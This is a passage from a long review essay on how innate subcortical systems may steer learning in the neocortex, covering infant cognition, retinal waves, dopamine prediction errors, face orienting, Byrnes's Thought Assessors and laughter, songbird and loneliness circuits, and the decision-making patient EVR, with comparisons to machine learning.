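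Developmental biologists have since found strong evidence for a version of the protomap. Signalling molecules spread across the embryonic cortex from sources near its edges, and their concentrations around a cell help determine which genes it switches on. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove gave mouse embryos an extra source of one such molecule, FGF8, at the back of the cortex. Some of the mice grew a second, partial copy of the area that maps the whiskers. In mutant mice whose thalamic fibres never reach the cortex, the boundaries between regions of gene activity still look normal at birth.

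The neocortex is therefore not a literally uniform sheet. It could still learn from scratch, because an area can have a fixed position, its own connections and its own learning rate while containing nothing useful at birth. Learning from scratch is harder to reconcile with the orientation-selective neurons found in the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids have been sewn shut. The reader who raised this with Byrnes argued that edges have been around for as long as eyes, so it would make sense for evolution to give the cortex a head start on detecting them.

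Sharma and colleagues caution that many such experiments started only after some tuning and an orderly map already existed, so they tested whether activity maintains the map, not whether it creates it. Eyes also produce activity of their own before they open. Byrnes can argue that the cortex learned to detect edges from this activity, which would still be learning within a lifetime.

Brain *organoids* are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, and they are never connected to eyes or any other sense organ. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, published in its final form in November 2025, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on a chip with 26,400 recording sites. The neurons fired in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds. On average, 28% of the recorded neurons formed a "backbone" that fired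 in every burst in roughly the same order, and this order held for hours.

Slices of newborn mouse cortex and organoids grown from mouse cells produced similar sequences. Mouse neurons that the researchers separated and let reconnect in a flat dish also fired in bursts, but they did not produce similar sequences. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how developing tissue organises itself, not just on contact between cortical neurons.

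The experiment doesn't support the description, in UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), of the sequences as instructions for understanding the world. Organoids receive no sensory input, and nobody has shown that their sequences stand for edges, objects or anything else. Some of the organoids were also many months old, and months of spontaneous firing could have strengthened some connections over others. The results are, however, good evidence that cortical tissue generates structured activity without sensory input. A learner could use such activity as raw material, and Byrnes's hypothesis allows for that.

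### What infants expect of objects and people

Spelke's proposal that infants have core knowledge of objects and agents is a more serious challenge, because it concerns knowledge of the world. Infants can't report what they expect, so psychologists measure how long infants look at an event, assuming that they look longer when something surprises them.

In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung upwards and back like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped on reaching it. This suggests that they expected the box to still exist and to block the screen. Critics have argued that the infants were responding to how familiar the screen's motion was.

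Amanda Woodward found a similar effect for agents in 1998. Six-month-olds watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same one, as if they had understood what the person wanted.

By five or six months, though, infants have already had a lot of experience. Byrnes calculates that even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. Later work by Woodward and her colleagues suggests that some of that experience matters. Three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things well, showed the effect after a few minutes of picking up toys with sticky mittens, but not without this practice.

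Newborns are better evidence but harder to test. Four-month-olds who see the two ends of a rod moving together behind a block seem to perceive a single rod, but in a 1990 experiment newborns appeared to see two separate pieces. A later experiment with a different kind of motion found that newborns could see one rod, so those in the first experiment may have failed because they perceived the motion poorly, not because they lacked the concept of a partly hidden object.

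Byrnes also worries that newborns' behaviour may be misread. Two respected books state as fact that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

Even an unlearned skill might not come from the cortex. Byrnes cites a 2023 argument by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. If they are right, where a newborn looks is mostly evidence about the brainstem. A cortex that doesn't yet control movement could still contain expectations, though, so their argument weakens the evidence for innate cortical knowledge but isn't evidence that such knowledge is absent.

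Some of what looks like core knowledge might also grow out of something much simpler. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues in which an infant starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The object causing the motion is usually a hand, so the system can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. It can then use an innate face detector to learn to tell where people are looking, since people tend to look at what their hands are doing. The model shows that infants could acquire a concept like this quickly from a small innate bias, but it doesn't show that they actually do so.

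### Development as a schedule

The reader who challenged Byrnes asked whether a brain's initial state is supposed to end when the first synapses form, when the surplus ones disappear, or at birth. An engineer sets a network's starting weights before training it, but a brain grows and learns at the same time.

Byrnes responded by asking instead whether a program that does the same useful things as the neocortex, and for the same reasons, could look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. The reader agreed that it could, but expected it to take longer to train without evolution's shortcuts.

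*Retinal waves* are one possible shortcut. Before the eyes can see, bursts of activity spread across the retina and into the brain. Cells that are close together fire together, so the timing of the activity indicates which fibres come from neighbouring points. In computer models, the waves are enough to produce orderly maps and neurons that detect edges. Ge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the waves in young mice tend to move in the same direction as the scenery will later move past the animal when it runs forward. Disrupting this bias impaired motion detection when the eyes opened. They measured this impairment in the superior colliculus, which is part of the brainstem rather than the neocortex.

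Some researchers therefore compare the waves to pre-training on artificial data. Byrnes objects that they carry far too little information. Suppose that a wave crosses the retina every minute for ten days and that 100 bits describe each wave's starting point, path and speed. The total is

$$10\times 24\times 60\times 100 \approx 1.4\times10^{6}\ \text{bits}.$$

A human eye is thought to send the brain about 10 million bits per second, so ten days of waves would contain less information than one second of sight. Even if the estimate for the waves is a thousand times too low, they would contain less information than three minutes of sight.

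The waves also come from circuits that the genome built. Apart from chance, they can't contain any information about the world that wasn't already in the genome. They use a small amount of inherited information to adjust a large number of synapses. A language model's pre-training is very different, because the text gives it facts that its designers never put in.

The retinal waves carry little information but can still be useful, because a map of neighbouring points is simple to describe and important to get right. Byrnes guesses that real images would teach this map nearly as well and that the waves save a few days. The reader thought the waves might be better than real images, because they change from coarse patterns to fine ones as the brain matures, while the outside world doesn't change to match an infant's stage of development. Neither could cite a direct test, which would require replacing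 an animal's retinal waves with natural images.

Timing still matters after the eyes open. If one of a kitten's eyes stays shut for several weeks early in life, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and the closed eye sees poorly afterwards. The same treatment has little effect on an adult cat. Neuroscientists call this early window a *critical period*. The monkeys raised without faces may have missed one. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by some of the same researchers, reports that their face regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys had seen faces. The end of a critical period isn't always final, since some drugs can make an adult cortex highly adjustable again.

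In machine-learning terms, a critical period is a high learning rate that later falls. The order in which regions learn can also matter. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, simulated a visual cortex with one pathway for where things are and another for what they are. As Byrnes recounts it, the model learned nothing useful unless the "where" pathway trained first and the "what" pathway joined later. Specifying such a schedule takes little genetic information.

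The cortex also makes more synapses than it keeps. In human visual cortex, synapse density peaks within the first year and falls by roughly 40% over childhood, while the frontal areas continue losing synapses into adolescence or later. This *pruning* is partly a way of learning, because active connections are more likely to survive. The genome can therefore provide an excess of rough connections, and experience determines which ones remain.

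A baby's senses sharpen over the same period. Newborns see very blurred images, and their vision takes years to reach adult sharpness. The early blur might help them learn to recognise faces. Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) trained networks on this task, and those that saw blurred pictures before sharp ones coped better with a range of blur than those that saw only sharp ones. The researchers suggest that early blur forces a learner to use the overall arrangement of a face instead of small details. This may be why children who have cataracts removed late, and so miss the blurred stage, often have trouble with faces. However, it is hard to separate the effect of missing that stage from the other effects of years without normal sight.

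### What an intermediate view has to explain

Anyone who thinks the neocortex starts out as neither a blank sheet nor a set of ready-made modules has to explain how experience can create a region for faces, or even for written words, in nearly the same place in every brain. Arcaro and colleagues propose a mechanism based on a rough map of the retina. In monkeys, this map is already present at birth throughout the visual system, including the areas that will later recognise objects. Part of the map represents mainly the centre of gaze, and part represents mainly the edges of the visual field.

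Young monkeys find faces rewarding and look straight at them, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that handles the centre of gaze. Connections that respond to faces grow stronger there and displace neighbouring connections, until a face patch forms. Scenes fill the whole visual field, so their patches form where the map responds most to the edges. This account doesn't require an innate template of a face. It also fits the reading patch, which forms in tissue that already responded most to the centre of gaze.

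The deprived monkeys are a good test of the proposal because they lacked face patches but had normal maps of the retina, even where the patches should have been. The missing patches are hard to explain if the neocortex starts with ready-made modules, as is the presence of a map at birth if it starts as a blank slate.

The rewired ferrets also fall between the extremes. Their individual neurons were tuned as sharply as normal ones, but the layout was less orderly. In normal visual cortex, preferred orientations are arranged around points like the blades of a pinwheel, with about 4.5 such points per square millimetre. Sharma and colleagues found only 1.1 in the rewired auditory cortex. The rewired cortex's long-range connections were more regularly spaced than those of normal auditory cortex but less so than those of visual cortex.

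Some of this could reflect unusual input from the eye. But *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that visual input changed the connections between the two hemispheres but not the wiring from thalamus to cortex. Experience can apparently remodel some kinds of connection much more easily than others.

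Byrnes could accept nearly all of this, since he counts maps and large-scale wiring as architecture. A cortical circuit that produced useful outputs before any activity could train it would count against his view. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024) reports something close to this in zebrafish. Larvae raised in a drug that silenced their neurons could follow moving patterns once the drug had washed out. Fish have no neocortex, so Byrnes can attribute the skill to the kind of circuit he already considers innate. The same result in a mammal's visual cortex would be much harder for him to explain.

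## How subcortical systems direct what the neocortex learns

If the location of face patches depends on where a young monkey's gaze repeatedly places faces in its visual field, the monkey must already tend to look at faces. That tendency must exist before the cortex can recognise a face, and its most likely sources are subcortical.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes how such a system could teach someone about spiders. Suppose a spider runs across the corner of a room while a person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift:

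1. A circuit in or near the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, detects a small skittering shape.

2. The brainstem makes the person tense, turns their eyes towards the shape and forces the cortex to attend to it. The daydream stops.

3. Connections in the striatum and amygdala change, so that the cortical activity now representing the spider can trigger the same tension later.

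Afterwards, the person tenses up just from hearing that a spider is behind them. If their attention didn't shift to the spider first, they might learn to fear whatever else they were thinking about instead. Byrnes thinks the brainstem also controls how fast these connections change, and that it keeps the rate near zero while the person is imagining things rather than looking at them.

The detector is crude and responds to blobs and movement, so it reacts to centipedes and misses a motionless venomous spider. The visual cortex could do much better, but if it learns from scratch, the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will represent spiders, so it can't wire those neurons to a fear response. Byrnes concludes that each sense needs a second, innate processor. Taste, for example, has both a cortical area and a nucleus in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this duplication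 as an example of clumsy design, whereas Byrnes would deliberately build it into an artificial brain.

One critic, in an exchange with Byrnes under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, objected that fear would attach to everything the cortex was representing at the time, including the dark corner, a person nearby and the fabric of one's clothes. Byrnes replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so the cortex represents fewer things at once than the critic assumed. Repetition should also help link the fear to the spider, which, unlike the fabric, is there every time.

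Subcortical systems can therefore direct learning through reward, arousal and attention. Reward changes which actions an animal repeats, and arousal can change how quickly its neural connections adjust. Attention changes what information the cortex learns from, even when it learns without reward. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for machines, in which one system would learn by observing, another would learn by acting, and a third would send internal control signals to switch between them.

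### Reward prediction error

Reward is the best understood of these signals. An animal doesn't learn much from a reward it fully expects, so theories of learning since the 1970s have relied on surprise. The standard measure of surprise in reinforcement learning is the *reward prediction error*,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $s$ is the situation the animal was in, $s'$ is the one it has just entered, and $r$ is the reward it received in between. $V$ is the learned value function, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The learner replaces $V(s)$ with $V(s)+\alpha\delta$, which moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new estimate, $r+\gamma V(s')$.

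Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth $r=1$, which ends the trial. Its current estimate for the light is 0.4, and $\gamma=0.9$. When the juice arrives,

$$\delta = 1 + 0.9\times 0 - 0.4 = 0.6.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the estimate for the light rises to $0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.7$. On the next trial the juice produces an error of only 0.3. The light now produces an error of $0+0.9\times0.7-0=0.63$, because it comes on when the monkey expects nothing. After many trials the error at the juice falls to zero and the error at the light approaches 0.9. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is $-1$.

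The light can thus act as a teaching signal for whatever predicts it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that comparing estimates from one moment to the next lets an animal learn during periods without reward, and so connect events that are far apart in time.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that neurons in the midbrain of macaques behave much like $\delta$. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the striatum and parts of the cortex. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, they fired more when juice came unexpectedly but not when the monkey expected it. After training, they responded instead to the cue that predicted the juice, and they fired less when expected juice didn't come. The timing of their firing also fits $\delta$. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that if juice comes late, firing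 drops when the juice was due and rises when it arrives.

These recordings show only a correlation, but later experiments manipulated the neurons. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts sugar, it normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because it already expects the sugar. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the second cue, apparently because the activation acted as a prediction error.

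Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the theory as among the most influential in neuroscience, though not free of controversy. Some of the mismatches are minor. A neuron can't fire less than zero times a second, so dopamine neurons have less room to signal bad surprises than good ones. Others are harder to fit into the formula:

- Some dopamine neurons in rats do the opposite of what the formula predicts, firing more when an expected reward fails to come. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* links this response to the rats changing their behaviour to get the next reward.

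- The signal differs between places. In *Reward-Induced Phasic Dopamine Release in the Monkey Ventral Striatum and Putamen*, a missing reward always lowered dopamine in one part of the striatum but sometimes raised it in another.

- In one region of the striatum, dopamine seems to reflect an incomplete prediction. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* matched it with an error that used only the stimulus in front of the animal, and left out what the animal could have predicted from the stimulus being absent.

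- Monkeys' dopamine neurons also responded to large pictures that brought no reward. According to *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli*, few of these responses depended much on whether the monkey could predict the picture.

Individual neurons also vary a lot around these averages. In a rat experiment reported in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, 13 of 44 neurons changed their firing significantly when outcomes were better than expected, and 7 did when outcomes were worse than expected.

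Researchers also disagree about how the brain could compute $\delta$. With this formula, detecting that juice is late requires a separate estimate for each moment after the light. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object that earlier models gave the brain a ready-made set of timers for every stimulus, which would be unworkable for an animal that encounters huge numbers of stimuli. They propose that the brain also learns its representation of time. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* raises the possibility that part of the signal regulates the animal's current behavior rather than contributing to learning.

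So dopamine does carry something like a prediction error, and this error can cause learning, but the brain probably doesn't broadcast a single number $\delta$. The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a reward. It describes how value spreads from juice to a light, but not why juice is good. If subcortical systems direct learning through reward, their main contribution is the reward term, $r$.

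### How newborns come to learn about faces

The best-studied example of subcortical guidance in human development relies on attention rather than a reward such as juice. In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved paddle-shaped pictures slowly past babies who were minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues found much the same in 1991 and reported that the tendency faded in the second month.

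The fading was puzzling, because babies get better at recognising faces over the same period. Johnson and Morton proposed that two processes were at work, which they called Conspec and Conlern. Conspec is present at birth, runs through the superior colliculus and related structures, and turns the baby towards anything with roughly the layout of a face. Conlern is a learning process in the cortex. Conspec contains almost no information about faces, perhaps only that they have two dark blobs above a third, but it keeps real faces in the baby's view while the cortex is starting to learn. As the cortex matures, it takes over control of where the baby looks.

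Johnson had already seen this division in chicks. A newly hatched chick prefers to approach something with a head and neck like a hen's, and then learns what its own mother looks like. Damage to one forebrain region stops the chick from learning about a particular object but leaves the initial preference intact.

In human babies the evidence for a subcortical route is less direct. The superior colliculus gets much of its input from the half of each retina that sees the outer side of the visual field. When Francesca Simion and colleagues covered one of each newborn's eyes, the babies preferred face-like patterns on the outer side but not on the side nearer the nose. The cortical learning that follows is easier to see. Dupoux and colleagues cite the finding that six-month-olds can tell both individual monkeys and individual people apart by their faces, whereas nine-month-olds can do this only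 with people, because their perception has specialised in the faces they see.

Newborns may be drawn to top-heavy patterns in general rather than to faces. Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Simion reported in 2004 that newborns also preferred a scrambled face with most of its features in the upper half to one with most of them in the lower half. The newborns had no clear preference between a top-heavy scrambled face and a normal one. A general preference for top-heavy patterns would explain many of the earlier results, but it doesn't easily explain a 2005 finding that newborns lose interest in a face-like pattern when the blobs are light on a dark background. For Johnson and Morton's purposes, the detector needn't be specific to faces, because few other things in front of a newborn are top-heavy, dark on light and moving.

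A more serious problem is that the cortex may be involved from the start. In 2019 Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old and found responses to face-like patterns that seemed to come from the cortex, partly from areas that handle faces in adults. In 2024 a team led by Richard Krauzlis found neurons in the superior colliculus of adult macaques that responded more to faces than to other objects within 40 milliseconds, before the face patches respond. This fast response apparently depends on the cortex, at least in adults, because when the team silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, the superior colliculus stopped responding to almost all images, including faces. That makes the response weaker evidence for Conspec than it first appeared. A newborn's brain could be wired differently, but nobody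 has shown that it is.

It is also unclear how much a baby needs Conspec. Head-mounted cameras show that one- to three-month-olds have a face in view for about a quarter of the time they are awake, largely because adults keep leaning over them. With that much exposure, the cortex might learn about faces without any bias in where the baby looks. A decisive experiment would disable the bias in newborn animals, raise them among faces, and see whether face patches still form. The monkeys raised without seeing faces don't test this because they had no faces to learn from. Newborns do orient toward faces, and this would help them learn, but no one has shown that cortical face learning depends on it.

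### Linking learned concepts to innate reactions

A detector for blobs can't explain the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, an example given in Asterisk. The feeling presumably draws on something innate, but no innate circuit can represent "admired scientist", a concept the person's cortex built over decades. As with spiders, the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will represent it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the term *symbol grounding problem* for the general difficulty of connecting symbols with what they stand for.

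Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which makes this problem unavoidable. He compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's software that implements the company's particular rules, such as how to calculate a tax. The steering subsystem has rules for behaviors such as eating, fleeing and mating, but those rules can refer only to what the subsystem can detect.

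His solution is a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he calls *Thought Assessors* and places mainly in the striatum and nearby regions such as the amygdala. Each one predicts a single innate signal, for instance that the person is about to cry, get goosebumps or taste something sweet. In the simplest version, assessor $k$ takes a weighted sum of cortical activity $c$ and adjusts its weights $w_k$ whenever it is wrong:

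$$p_k = w_k\cdot c,\qquad \Delta w_k = \eta\,(g_k-p_k)\,c,$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction, $g_k$ is what the steering subsystem does a moment later, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The assessor doesn't need to know what any cortical neuron represents. If certain neurons tend to be active just before the person cries, their weights grow, and it makes no difference that they happen to stand for kittens shivering in the rain.

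The predictions then feed back into the steering subsystem, which usually acts on them, so just thinking of the kittens can bring on tears. When the subsystem has better information, such as pain or a taste, it overrides the prediction, and the override corrects the assessor. One assessor predicts how good or bad the current thought is overall, so it works roughly like a value function. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmer on the way, but they keep walking because this assessor keeps predicting something good from the thought of the sweater.

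Byrnes doubts that this value is the sum of all future rewards, as it is in the usual formula. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. He thinks the brain predicts something closer to the next reward, whenever it comes.

#### Laughter

Laughter is Byrnes's most fully developed example. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he accepts the common view that it evolved as a signal of play. Young animals fight and chase each other for practice, and the signal keeps a play-fight from turning into a real one. Dogs bow, and rats chirp ultrasonically when they wrestle or when a researcher tickles them. Byrnes proposes an innate rule by which the hypothalamus or brainstem produces laughter when it has some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence that other individuals are around.

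In a baby, the evidence can come directly from the senses. Tickling touches vulnerable parts of the body unexpectedly, while a parent's familiar voice and smell signal safety. People can predict their own touch, which would also explain why they can't tickle themselves. Each time the baby laughs or startles, the Thought Assessors learn which cortical patterns came just before. After some years, the patterns that predict a small threat include embarrassment, a broken taboo and a risk to one's status, and those that predict safety include being among friends. The same rule can then make an adult laugh at an awkward remark, even though evolution built in no response specific to remarks.

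Experiments on rats support parts of this. Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht reported in 2016 that rats chirped much less when tickled on a high, brightly lit platform, which frightens them. This is expected if the response requires safety. But the researchers could also make rats chirp by stimulating the area of cortex that represents touch on the trunk, so the cortex may do more than supply predictions. Brecht's group later found neurons in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, that respond to both tickling and play, and blocking activity there reduced play. Asterisk presents the rat experiments as having found the circuits that Byrnes predicted. Byrnes is more cautious and thinks nobody has yet studied the right group of neurons. Even if the periaqueductal grey is necessary for laughing, it might not weigh danger against safety. It might just coordinate breathing and the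 voice, which is the role Gresham College gives it in human laughter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* also discusses rival theories of what makes people laugh, including superiority over others, relief of tension, incongruity, and play. A reader commenting on *A theory of laughter* said that inventing a joke feels like looking for the most interesting clash between two ways of seeing a situation, with no attention to danger. Incongruity seems to explain puns better, but it can't explain all laughter. When Robert Provine studied people talking in public places, his assistants judged only 10 to 20% of the comments just before a laugh to be even slightly funny. More typical comments included "I'll see you guys later!"

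Byrnes admits he can explain away most counterexamples by saying the rule is simplified, or that "danger" is a rough word for some unidentified signal. He accepts that critics could fairly call this unfalsifiable. Finding the neurons involved would make it testable, because researchers could then check their inputs.

#### How much of this is conjecture

The general idea, that the brain learns to predict several innate reactions separately, has better support than the story about laughter. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a particular lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth. The rats began to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them severely salt-deficient, a state they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before tasting any more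 salt.

A learner that stored only one value for the lever would have kept avoiding it until new experience produced a positive $\delta$. The rats must have stored a prediction of salt separately from any judgement about whether salt was good, and an innate circuit then evaluated that prediction according to what the body needed. Thought Assessors would explain this, but so would other models in which an animal predicts specific outcomes and evaluates them afresh. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the predictors are where Byrnes puts them or that there are hundreds of them.

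Fruit flies offer some support for the idea that brains use many training signals. According to Asterisk, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. Byrnes is very confident about innate detectors and learned predictors, but he considers the particular social circuits he proposes much more speculative. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says that his examples only roughly indicate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for.

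The boundary between the subsystems is also partly conjecture. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the cortex, since prediction errors arise there. He agreed that cortical activity must feed into the calculation of reward, and that when a connection runs from one subsystem to the other, it is somewhat arbitrary which one to credit.

Byrnes distinguishes signals that a learner needs to become intelligent from those that mainly affect what it wants. He puts curiosity in the first group, and perhaps also a pull towards faces and speech, because a learner with curiosity alone might spend its life studying the shapes of clouds. He puts social instincts in the second group because some people with very unusual social feelings, including high-functioning sociopaths, are clearly intelligent. However, these people still have some social instincts and grew up being taught by others,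 so they are weak evidence about a learner with no social instincts.

### Songbirds, lonely mice and cell types

Songbirds allow a stronger test than laughter because researchers can measure exactly what the bird sings. A young male zebra finch memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times until he can match it. He gets no food for doing well, so any reward must come from inside his brain.

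In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing adult finches. They played a distorted sound over one syllable about half the times the bird sang it. The neurons fired less when the syllable sounded wrong and more when it sounded right, as they do after an unexpected reward. In 2018 two other teams stimulated dopamine release only when a syllable fell within a certain range of pitch. Over the following days, the birds shifted the syllable towards the pitch that had brought extra dopamine. Changing the dopamine signal therefore changed what the birds learned, as the second claim of the two-stage account requires.

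When a male sings to a female, according to Asterisk, the same circuits suppress their error signals, and he performs the song instead of practising it. In Byrnes's theory, the bird first learns something like a Thought Assessor that measures how well a sound matches the song he remembers, then uses it to train his singing.

Song learning in birds is only a qualified example of a subcortical system directing learning. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain deliver the teaching signal, but that signal depends on comparing the bird's own singing with a song it heard and remembered, and the comparison seems to involve higher auditory areas. The teaching signal therefore depends partly on earlier learning. Birds also have no neocortex, although they have related tissue that performs some of the same functions.

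The hypothalamic circuits for loneliness are a mammalian example. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is alone, and others that respond when it rejoins its companions. Isolation is unpleasant for mice and makes them more sociable when they are reunited. These circuits seem to rely mainly on touch, a simple bodily cue, to detect something as complicated as company. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a divider, but couldn't touch them, behaved on reunion much as if they had been completely alone.

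Dulac's team described what these neurons do as "social homeostasis". The hypothalamus regulates temperature, salt and energy by detecting departures from a set level and triggering responses that correct them. The term suggests that it might regulate social contact in the same way, by making a lonely mouse approach others, without training the cortex. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* discusses evidence that social contact can become unpleasant after long isolation, which could mean that the set level drifts.

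Regulation and teaching aren't exclusive, though. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that reward simply is a move back towards the body's set levels:

$$r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1}),$$

where $H_t$ is the state of the body and $D$ measures how far it is from where it should be. On this view a thermostat becomes a teacher as soon as its readings reach a system that can learn. The loneliness experiments show that the hypothalamus produces the state and the motivation. They don't show what the cortex learns from it. Evidence from people is even thinner because, as the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre points out, the hypothalamus is too small for ordinary brain scans to show readily.

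The same ambiguity affects the evidence from cell types. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, sorting millions of cells into types by which genes each cell was using. Two of the atlases distinguished about 5,000 types each. A disproportionate number of these types were in the hypothalamus, the midbrain and the rest of the brainstem, although the cortex is much larger.

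Asterisk argues that this is to be expected if evolution specified the subcortical teacher in detail and gave the neocortical learner a fairly generic design. A neocortex that runs much the same algorithm everywhere can reuse a small set of cell types, while each special-purpose rule for mating or fleeing may need its own. The inference is reasonable, and the atlases could have shown the opposite pattern.

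But the same regions also control breathing, swallowing, body temperature, sleep and the release of hormones. These jobs need many chemically distinct neurons whether or not any of them teach the cortex. The number of cell types is also an imperfect measure of innate information, because two areas made of identical cells could have very different innate wiring. One of the 2023 atlases reported that the cortex and neighbouring regions have fewer types, but these differ more from each other. The atlases suggest that genes specify a lot about subcortical systems, but they don't show how much of this is for teaching. To find out, researchers would have to trace which of these cells influence dopamine, attention or learning rates, and then change their activity while an animal learns.

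### A patient who could hardly decide

If innate reactions contribute to the value function, losing them should make people bad at choosing even when their knowledge is intact. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described such a person to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). After a stroke or an accident, the man felt no emotion. He was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution may have hardcoded emotions that adjust the human value function, and that people may need these emotions to be effective.

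He named no source, but the story closely resembles the case of EVR, a patient Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985 and Damasio later wrote about under the name Elliot. EVR was an accountant who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35, which left damage to the lower and middle parts of both frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a venture others had warned him about, and could spend hours discussing the menus, seating and atmosphere of restaurants without choosing one. Damasio found that EVR could describe the tragedies in his life without seeming to feel much about them.

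Damasio argued that people normally narrow their options using bodily feelings they associate with past outcomes. His group tested this with a card game in which two decks pay well but lose more in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck and learned to avoid the bad decks. Patients with damage like EVR's didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing them.

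Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more carefully and found that by the time players were choosing well, they usually knew which decks were better, so they might not have needed a bodily hint. The bad decks also pay well at first, so players have to reverse an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came sooner, patients did about as well as healthy players. The patients may have had trouble updating the value they gave a deck, rather than lacking the emotion behind that value.

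The location of EVR's damage also doesn't fit a simple version of Sutskever's suggestion. The surgery spared his hypothalamus and brainstem, but he lost cortex that connects knowledge about a situation with emotional and bodily reactions. On Byrnes's scheme, that cortex is part of the learning subsystem. The case is therefore evidence that good decisions need communication between the learning subsystem and these subcortical regions, but it doesn't show that evolution fixed the content of the reactions. *On Dwarkesh Patel's second interview with Ilya Sutskever* presents the case in nearly the opposite way, as a sign of how robust people are, because so much of EVR's thinking survived.

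Sutskever hedged his own reading, telling Patel that a system might get the equivalent of emotions from pre-training, though this wasn't obvious to him. He also said that a value function makes reinforcement learning more efficient but doesn't make anything new possible. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a learner without a value function has to wait until the game ends.

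EVR also had 35 years of normal emotion in which to learn before his injury, so his case concerns how people use values more than how they acquire them. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two patients whose cases are more relevant to how people acquire values. Both had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. As adults they made poor decisions, like EVR, but they also reasoned about moral and social problems at the level of young children, which patients injured as adults generally don't. They seemed never to have learned the rules that EVR still knew. There were only two patients, and the early damage may have harmed other abilities too, but we would expect this pattern if emotional reactions help teach the cortex about other people.

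## What changed in humans, and whether culture is a third stage

The two stages of learning can't explain on their own why human intelligence is so general. Rats and macaques also have a neocortex, a hypothalamus that supplies rewards, and a lifetime in which to learn, but they don't do algebra. Human learning must differ somehow, and researchers have proposed a larger brain, slower development, changes in dopamine and social motivation, and the knowledge that people pass on to one another.

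### More neurons in an ordinary primate brain

An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. For a long time, the standard explanation for human intelligence was that the human brain is unusually large for the body. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thought the number of neurons was more likely to matter, and that nobody had counted them properly. She turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in small samples, checks what share carry a marker for neurons, and multiplies to estimate the total.

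Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that brain mass $M$ grows with the number of neurons $N$ at very different rates in rodents and primates:

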